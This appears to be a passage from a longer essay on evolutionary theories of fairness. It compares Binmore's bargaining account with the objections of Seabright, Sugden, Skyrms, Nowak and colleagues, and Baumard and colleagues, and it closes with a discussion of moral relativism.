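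Spectators in both Los Angeles and Osaka rewarded people in proportion to their work, as the prediction about effort requires. But people in the same society can disagree about whether effort should count at all. Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden describe experiments in which each person's earnings depended on how much they produced and on a randomly set price. Some participants were egalitarians, some were meritocrats, and between 20 and 30 per cent were libertarians, who accepted even differences due to luck. Everyone knew where the differences in earnings came from and faced the same choices, so different circumstances can't explain the disagreement.

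The prediction about status looks weakest. Some evidence on wealth fits it, since richer Orma players in Kenya gave more to a common fund, as they were expected to in village collections. But wealth isn't the same as status, and Binmore's examples count against the prediction. The earlier essay mentions that a poor relative who took too large a helping at a nineteenth-century dinner would be in trouble. It also suggests that people tolerate a leader's larger share by crediting the leader with the worth of the whole group. Binmore regards this as a stressful pretence, but people who sincerely accept it will call the larger share fair.

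A more cautious prediction would be that no lasting society gives people less because they worked harder or are in greater need. These experiments don't contradict it, but most other theories of fairness would also predict this.

Binmore also relies on anthropologists' reports that foragers from Greenland to the Kalahari shared meat roughly equally and had no bosses. Similar customs in such different places could reflect a shared instinct. But all these people hunted animals that were hard to catch and too large for one family, so they may have solved the same problem separately. Another reason for caution is the earlier essay's argument that recent foragers are a poor model for prehistoric ones.

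### Why not just bargain?

The economist Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, accepts that morality evolved but questions whether Binmore has explained what a sense of justice was for. Binmore assumes that people cooperate with non-relatives because others will punish them if they don't. This requires foragers to have watched one another closely. But people in such close contact could have bargained over meat directly, and hard bargainers would have done better than people who first imagined themselves in someone else's position.

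Binmore answers that fairness evolved for situations in which people can't bargain face to face. Seabright replies that people who were often out of one another's sight could also cheat. A forager alone in the forest who found honey could eat some and hide the rest. Seabright thinks it possible but unlikely that foragers could detect cheats and yet be unable to negotiate, because a group needs to meet only occasionally to agree on its rules, while punishing cheats takes constant attention.

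Seabright's own solution is that people evolved a real willingness to repay kindness and punish cheating, even when this leaves them worse off. Such people make good partners because they will return a favour even when nobody is checking. A few of them can also improve everyone else's behaviour, since selfish people then gain by appearing trustworthy. In his account, a theory of justice develops when people reflect on what they owe one another. If you fed me when I was hungry, the best time for me to repay you is when you are hungry, and I have to imagine your position to know when that is.

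This is a persuasive reply to the claim that fear of punishment is enough, but it doesn't refute Binmore's proportional rule. Seabright thinks the rest of the theory would be stronger with these motives added.

### Who goes first at a crossroads?

Robert Sugden raises a more fundamental objection in a comment published with Binmore's lecture. He imagines two drivers approaching a crossroads from opposite directions, one wanting to go straight on and the other to turn across the first one's path. If Binmore is right, each driver imagines what the two would agree to if neither knew which driver they would be, and they avoid a collision because they reach the same answer.

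Sugden thinks drivers do something much simpler. They let whoever arrives first go first, because they expect other drivers to do the same. This rule probably spread because it is easy to learn and works in many situations. Drivers also feel that anyone who breaks it is behaving unfairly, because they have relied on it and are harmed when others ignore it. On this view, which Sugden takes from David Hume, people need no special procedure for fairness.

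In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms shows how equal division could become a convention even among creatures that can't reason about fairness. Suppose half a population demands a third of a cake and the other half demands two thirds. Those who demand a third always get it. Those who demand two thirds get it only when they meet someone who demands a third, which is half the time, so they also average a third. A newcomer who demands half would also succeed half the time but average only a quarter, so equal division can't spread. But if everybody already demands half, no other demand does better. Chance could lead a population to either state.

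Skyrms found that equal division has an advantage if people tend to meet others who behave as they do, because two people who each demand half do well together. In this example, suppose a fraction e of each person's meetings are with people who make the same demand and the rest are random. A newcomer who demands half then averages e/2 + 1/4, which is more than a third if e is above one sixth. Above that level, equal sharing can spread into the wasteful population even though nobody in it has any idea of justice.

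Binmore agrees with Sugden that norms usually develop gradually through culture. But he thinks Rawls and Harsanyi found something real about how fairness works, and he denies that he has confused evolution with rational choice. A Nash equilibrium is both where rational players should end up and where an evolutionary process stops, so a theorist can predict where evolution will lead by working out what rational bargainers would do.

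This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't show that drivers, or anyone else, reason from the original position. A more promising reply is that people use rules as short cuts. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues propose that ideal moral judgements are those rational bargainers would agree to, and that people approximate them with limited time and effort. "First come, first served" could be such a short cut. Any driver might arrive first, so people who didn't know which driver they would be could accept the rule. The crossroads example therefore doesn't distinguish the two theories very well.

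An experiment with a new game would better show whether each group had learned a general view of what each player was worth or only a habit for one game. The two Michigan groups' answers about what was fair implied weights of about 1.7 and 3.8 for player I. Suppose both groups were asked how players I and II should split $10, with both players getting nothing if they disagreed. If the groups kept their weights, the first would give player I about $6.30 and the second about $7.90. If both said $5, they had learned only a habit for one game. Binmore allows weights to change with the situation, so the new game would have to be similar enough to the old one that he would expect them to stay the same.

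### Reputations and partners

Sugden and Skyrms explain how people could settle on a division, but not why a responder would turn down money. In *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (2000), the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund offer an explanation based on reputation. Suppose proposers offer Bob $1 out of $10 if they have heard that he accepts such offers, and $5 otherwise. If he accepts $1 and half of the proposers hear about it, he averages $3. If he always refuses $1, he gets $5 each time. When nobody hears about past deals, refusing small offers only loses him money.

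Nowak and his co-authors found that fairness evolves in their model if proposers can learn something about the deals a responder has accepted before. This could explain why people refuse low offers even in anonymous experiments, if the habit evolved where people usually learned what deals others had accepted. It is less clear why people should think half is fair, since Bob in the example would do even better with a reputation for refusing anything under $6. The model also covers only offers and refusals, so it doesn't directly explain what people say is fair.

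Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, argue that the freedom to choose partners produces a more definite standard. If Ann puts three times as much effort into a joint task as Bob, she should get three times as much. If she got less, she could do better by taking a role like Bob's in three other tasks. More talented partners should also get more. Suppose two ordinary foragers find 6 kilograms of food together, and a pair with one skilled member finds 12. An ordinary forager can expect 3 kilograms elsewhere, so a skilled one who is hard to replace can ask for up to 9 of the 12.

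So far, a purely selfish person would behave the same way. Baumard and colleagues then add that people look for partners who are fair even when they could get away with cheating. A selfish person who only pretends to be fair may misjudge who is watching and lose their reputation, so being honestly fair may be the safest way to look fair. In a study they describe, 122 students in six secondary-school classes guessed better than chance how their classmates had behaved in an anonymous dictator game. The more generous students also tended to be friends with one another.

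Experiments on partner choice give some support to this account. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, found that people usually chose the richer of two equally fair partners, but preferred a poor, fair partner to a rich, stingy one. That preference was stronger when wealth was likely to change. A reputation for fairness is therefore valuable, but people with very different ideas of a fair share could each look for partners who met their own standard.

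*The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* develops this into an objection. In a community that considered it honest to give a low-born hunting partner a third of the meat, a hunter who gave half would lose food without gaining any reputation. Natural selection might therefore favour a wish to look good by local standards over a fixed preference for fair outcomes. Baumard and colleagues could answer that the low-born hunter should leave for a better partner, but there may be no better partner if every high-born hunter follows the same custom.

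Cleaner fish give another reason to doubt that partner choice is enough to create a moral sense. They eat parasites off larger fish but prefer the larger fish's protective mucus. If a cleaner takes too much mucus, its client can go to another cleaner. Redouan Bshary and Nichola Raihani point out that this leads to reasonably fair dealings, though the fish probably just learn what benefits them.

Cappelen and Tungodden also object that someone who contributes more through luck is just as valuable to a partner as someone who contributes more through effort. A market for partners should therefore lead people to accept rewards for luck, yet many reject them. Baumard and colleagues need an extra reason to distinguish luck from effort, perhaps that luck is a poor predictor of what a partner will contribute next time.

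A later version of the theory no longer relies only on the option to leave. In *Moral cognition as a Nash product maximizer*, André (2022) derives the generalised Nash solution from a trade-off between what a person gains now and how attractive they look as a future partner. Le Pargneux explains that the aim is to ensure partners don't regret having cooperated. The resulting formula is much the same as the one Binmore expects culture to reach in the long run.

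### Competition between groups

Cultural group selection offers an explanation on a larger scale. Many different norms can last within a group, because people who break them lose out. But some norms help a group to trade, raise children or fight better than others do, and a group with such norms may grow, absorb its neighbours or attract imitators, which spreads its norms. This requires no gene for a particular division, only that people learn the norms around them and are willing to enforce them. Joseph Henrich's explanation of fairness in market societies is close to this.

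This can explain lasting differences between societies and some similarities between successful ones. Its weakness is that one can think of a group benefit for almost any widespread norm after the fact. Other processes may also have the same result. Noë (2007) suggests in *Selection of human prosocial behavior through partner choice by powerful individuals* that powerful people and institutions may have favoured cooperative team members by choosing them as partners. If so, people may have learned to satisfy those in power, whose idea of good behaviour needn't involve equal shares.

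### What each theory expects of a group's judgements

The theories differ most clearly over what should happen when two groups have the same rules but settle on different divisions.

| Theory | Should ideas of fairness follow the group's division? | What would count against the theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Binmore | Yes, as the weights adjust | Weights that don't carry over to a similar game |
| Sugden | Yes, once people rely on the convention | People who rely on a settled convention but don't mind when others break it |
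| Nowak, Page and Sigmund | The model doesn't cover judgements | Refusals that don't increase when future partners can learn of them |
| Baumard and colleagues | No, if effort, talent and other options are the same | Lasting disagreement between groups that are alike in these ways |
| Cultural group selection | Yes, if people learn the local norm | Harmful norms that regularly spread from less successful groups to more successful ones |

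The median judgements at Michigan fit Binmore's theory and Sugden's equally well, but the disagreement within each group fits both less well.

The results seem to fit Baumard and colleagues' account less well, because no group had put in more effort or had better options elsewhere. They could reply that the shares evened out because players took turns in both roles, so a stronger test would keep each player in one role.

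None of these theories requires a fixed idea of the right split, but they differ on how much of the standard people inherit. Baumard and colleagues think people inherit the principle that rewards should match contributions. Binmore thinks they inherit a procedure but not its weights, and Sugden's theory requires only that people can learn a convention and resent being let down. Studies of twins, apes and young children can narrow down what people inherit, but they haven't shown that anyone inherits Binmore's proportional rule.

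### If groups disagree about fairness, can any of them be right?

Binmore draws a relativist conclusion. He argues that if our ancestors had come to share in some other way, we would find that way just as natural and well founded as our own. He writes, "I have no source of moral authority at all", and says the same is true of everyone else. He still wants a better society, and he thinks people with similar hopes can work together to change how they live, but they can't claim that fairness, apart from human custom, requires the change.

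The argument goes beyond what the experiments show. Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't by itself make the belief false or relative. Evolution may also explain why people can count, but it doesn't follow that the sum of two and two varies between cultures. A relativist can reply that people who miscount lions are likely to be killed, so natural selection favours accurate counting, while a fairness norm only has to get people to agree. This is a serious reply, but it assumes that people have no other way to find out what is fair, such as thinking carefully about the reasons for unequal shares, and the history of a norm can't establish that they have none.

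Relativists must also say whose standard counts. Seabright describes a woman from a traditional community in Africa who refuses to have her daughter circumcised, although her own mother wants it. She might be mistaken about her community's rules, or she might be arguing that she and her daughter belong to a wider society with different ones. A survey of the village would show what most people there think, which she probably knows already. At Michigan, too, "the group's standard" could mean the median answer or the answer of a student who disagreed with it.

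An opponent of relativism can try to explain the disagreement as bias. In the motorcycle case, for example, plaintiffs and defendants read the same testimony but disagreed about a fair settlement. The opponent can argue that if a person's view of fairness would reverse with their role, it is weak evidence of what is fair, so we should discount the judgements of people with an interest in the outcome and rely on informed spectators.

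This argument makes the moral assumption that a fair division doesn't depend on who is asking. Most people would probably accept this for a lawsuit, but they may be less willing to within a family or a clan, where many think they owe more to their own. Calling a judgement biased also implies that it should have matched something. A plaintiff's guess about the judge's award could be compared with the real award, but there is no figure to compare with a plaintiff's view of the fair settlement unless we already accept a standard of fairness.

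Bias also explains only some of the disagreement. The Michigan students had no side to favour, yet their groups differed, and spectators in different countries disagree about luck. The opponent could call the influence of upbringing a bias too, but then an unbiased spectator would be hard to find, because everyone has an upbringing. People with a stake in a dispute also sometimes know more about it. A teacher on strike may exaggerate what teachers deserve but understand the work much better than an outsider does, so it would make sense to discount her conclusion and still listen to her evidence.

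More surveys would not settle the question. If every informed spectator in the world approved of the same division, an opponent of relativism could say they had all recognised what was fair, while Binmore could say they had inherited the same procedure and happened to learn similar weights. If the spectators never agreed, Binmore could say there was nothing for them to discover, and his opponent could say some of them were wrong. Aristotle thought barbarians were natural slaves, and many of his contemporaries would have agreed. Someone who says slavery was unjust even then isn't making a claim about what a survey of ancient Greeks would have found.

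What people call fair still matters to anyone who has to make a decision. An arbitrator in a pay dispute who believes in impartiality has good reason to distrust a principle that each side would drop if their positions were reversed. She also has to know the local customs because, as Binmore points out, people won't accept a reform as fair if it seems unfair by the standards they are used to. If the custom is to pay women less for the same work, she can use that knowledge to predict how much resistance to expect, but she still has to decide whether the custom deserves any respect.
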